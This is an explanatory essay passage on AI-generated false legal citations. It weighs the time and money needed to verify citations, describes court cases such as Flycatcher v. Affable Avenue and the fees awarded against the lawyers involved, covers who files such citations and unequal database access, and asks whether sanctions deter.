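Bednar's trial largely avoided the problem. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, students had to base their first memo on the supplied sources alone, so they had no research to verify. In the last stage they had 20 minutes to revise another memo with AI, and some who started with strong drafts made them worse.

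A rough calculation shows when Yuvaraj would be right. Suppose a brief with 30 citations takes 20 hours to write without AI. Using o1-preview would save 2.4 to 5.6 hours, but checking the citations at six minutes each would take three hours. The lawyer could lose as much as 36 minutes or gain as much as 2.6 hours. If the brief took 40 hours without AI, the lawyer would gain 1.8 to 8.2 hours. So the paradox is most plausible for short documents with many citations. Even for these, the calculation understates the net time AI saves, because it assumes that a lawyer working without AI would spend no time on verification.

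Software can also make the check faster. In Worledge's trial, an assistant built on GPT-4.1 gave a verdict on each requirement with the relevant quotation from the file. Students with the assistant needed about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with about 49 without it. They caught most, but not all, of its mistakes. It saved the most time where they would otherwise have searched many pages for one fact. *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024) found that students finished 30% sooner with no loss of quality when AI highlighted the relevant text in legal complaints, but that AI summaries made no difference.

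These trials used models that are now old. Newer models should save more drafting time, but they don't yet remove the need for review. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the demanding legal tasks. Even with faster drafting, lawyers need time to understand a contract and judges need time to resolve a dispute, as Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, points out in Lawfare.

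If checking costs more than AI saves, a lawyer can do that task without AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists this among several options, which also include using AI only for the parts that are easy to verify, and verifying what one can while accepting some risk on the rest. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for a long factual summary, but not for citations in a court that requires the signer to verify them all.

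### Who pays when the filer doesn't check

When filers don't verify their citations, Liu and colleagues note, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the New York lawyer who had given up his database subscription, filed a brief with at least 13 invented cases and 8 real ones with false quotations, as Judge Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman asked him to "run" the corrected brief. MacMull and the judge both understood this as a request to check its citations, and MacMull refused.

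MacMull then had to write to the court, and he wrote again in August when he found a nonexistent case in Feldman's next brief. Failla also searched for a quotation that Feldman attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* and traced it to an article about that case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) reproduces her finding that the court and the other parties had spent significant resources on the faulty filings. Failla allowed MacMull to seek his fees.

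In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI errors, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The description fits Feldman, and if he is the lawyer, the order came 16 months after his first bad brief. The judge noted that the lawyers owed the money had got the "runaround" when they tried to collect it directly.

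Feldman argued that "only" 14 of his 60 cases were hallucinations, NYSBA reports. Checking all 60 at $30 each would have cost $1,800, less than a twentieth of the award. With that share of fakes, checking would have paid for itself if each fake caused a loss of $143. The difference is proportionally larger in *Lacey v. State Farm*, where the two law firms paid $31,100 over a brief whose 27 citations would have cost about $810 to check.

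Such comparisons make checking a typical brief look more worthwhile than it is, because they include only briefs that had errors and got caught. They also leave out unreimbursed losses. An opponent can recover fees, but a court is rarely compensated for its time. Bloomberg Law quotes Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, whose court is among the busiest in the country and has "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. In the brief filed in her case, the only real case the lawyer cited was one the opposing side had supplied.

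The court may be the only checker if the other side never appears. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments there and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the creditor should have lost outright, and another 10% should have been for smaller amounts. These errors did not necessarily involve AI, but they show what can get past a four-minute review.

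Cheaper drafting may increase the burden of checking. *AI Legal Labor and the Jevons Paradox* (2026) applies an observation from 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. If AI makes briefs cheaper, people will probably file more of them, and courts could face more false citations even if the error rate falls. Some of the extra filings would be welcome, since low-income Americans get inadequate or no legal help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

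### Unequal access to the law

Feldman had used the research service Casetext until Thomson Reuters bought it and merged it into Westlaw, and then found the subscription too expensive. Failla accepted that many lawyers have trouble getting unreported decisions, which often exist only in commercial databases. But she called the point a "red herring" in his case. The decision he should have cited came from New York's highest court, he had cited it correctly before, and it was the first result in his Google Scholar search. He also admitted he had a workable way to use Westlaw and Lexis.

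Other filers may have to rely on CourtListener despite the gaps described earlier. PACER, the federal courts' online system, has long charged ten cents a page, with a three-dollar cap on most documents. Judges' opinions are free there, but briefs and exhibits generally are not, so confirming what a party argued in an earlier case can cost money.

Canada comes closer to equal access because its law societies fund CanLII, a free database where a tenant without a lawyer can do the same basic look-up as a large firm. Ontario still makes signers certify their authorities, which suggests that free access alone doesn't solve the problem.

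### Who files false citations

Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases, up to October 2025, in which courts or opponents attributed false or inaccurate material to a lawyer's use of AI. Solo practitioners made up half of the 129 firms and public offices involved, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers made up another 40%. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool, and about half of those involved ChatGPT.

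Small firms have fewer people to check a draft and less money for databases. American plaintiffs' lawyers also often work for a share of the winnings, so they can't bill a client for three hours of checking. But Pfefferkorn points out that small practices dominate the American legal profession, and she had no figures on how many briefs each kind of firm files, so her data can't show that a small firm's brief is more likely to contain a false citation. Large firms may also be better at correcting errors before a judge writes about them.

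The same download contained 160 American cases involving people without lawyers, more than all the lawyers' cases together. People also seem to be representing themselves more often. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* compares prisoners' petitions with other federal cases across 89 districts, and estimates that self-representation in the other cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions by 2025.

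The hourly fee in the cost model doesn't apply to these people. Three hours of checking may cost them little in lost wages, but they may not know they need to check, and they will find it harder to tell whether a decision supports their argument. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines 153 accounts on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems. Most don't mention any verification, though some users may have checked without saying so. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Both methods are poor substitutes for reading the case itself.

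### Do penalties deter?

A lawyer who cares only about penalties will check citations when the expected penalty is larger than the cost of checking. At a 1.23% error rate, a 30-citation brief has a 31% chance of containing a false citation, as calculated earlier. A check that catches 90% of errors cuts that chance to about 4%. The $900 check therefore reduces the risk by 27 percentage points, or by 69 points at a 6.57% error rate. The table shows how likely a penalty must be, once a brief contains a false citation, for the check to be worth its cost. The first two amounts are the usual range that a New York judge described in April 2025.

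| Penalty | Chance needed at a 1.23% error rate | Chance needed at a 6.57% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | The check never pays | 87% |
| $5,000 | 66% | 26% |
| $39,000 | 8% | 3% |

Small fines are therefore weak deterrents unless lawyers expect to be caught most of the time, but large fee awards could work even if courts catch few offenders. Nobody knows how likely a penalty is. The calculation leaves out embarrassment, professional discipline and harm to the client, all of which strengthen the case for checking.

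A federal court in Indiana said in February 2025 that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct", in an order that Liu and colleagues quote. The number of cases kept rising that year while penalties grew, but AI use was growing too, so there might have been more cases without the penalties.

Penalties also can't deter people who don't know the risk, and in many of Pfefferkorn's cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI can invent material. Five lawyers appear in more than one of her cases, including one with four in 30 days, although some may have filed the later papers before anyone punished them for the first. Deterrence failed more clearly with Feldman, who filed a paper citing another non-existent case after the judge had warned him that she was considering sanctions.

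The other approach is to make checking easier, which helps honest filers as well as careless ones. In the cost model, reducing a look-up from six minutes to one affects the decision to check as much as making the loss six times larger. Liu and colleagues recommend better public access to legal data, automated checking tools and guidance for people without lawyers. Free look-up tools already exist, but people have to know about them.

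Courts could run such a tool whenever someone files a brief, and show the filer any citation it can't find. This should be a warning, not an automatic rejection, because free databases have gaps and rejection would penalise people who cite genuine authorities missing from them. The check would catch few real cases that are misused, but it would reach people who have never heard that a chatbot can invent cases.
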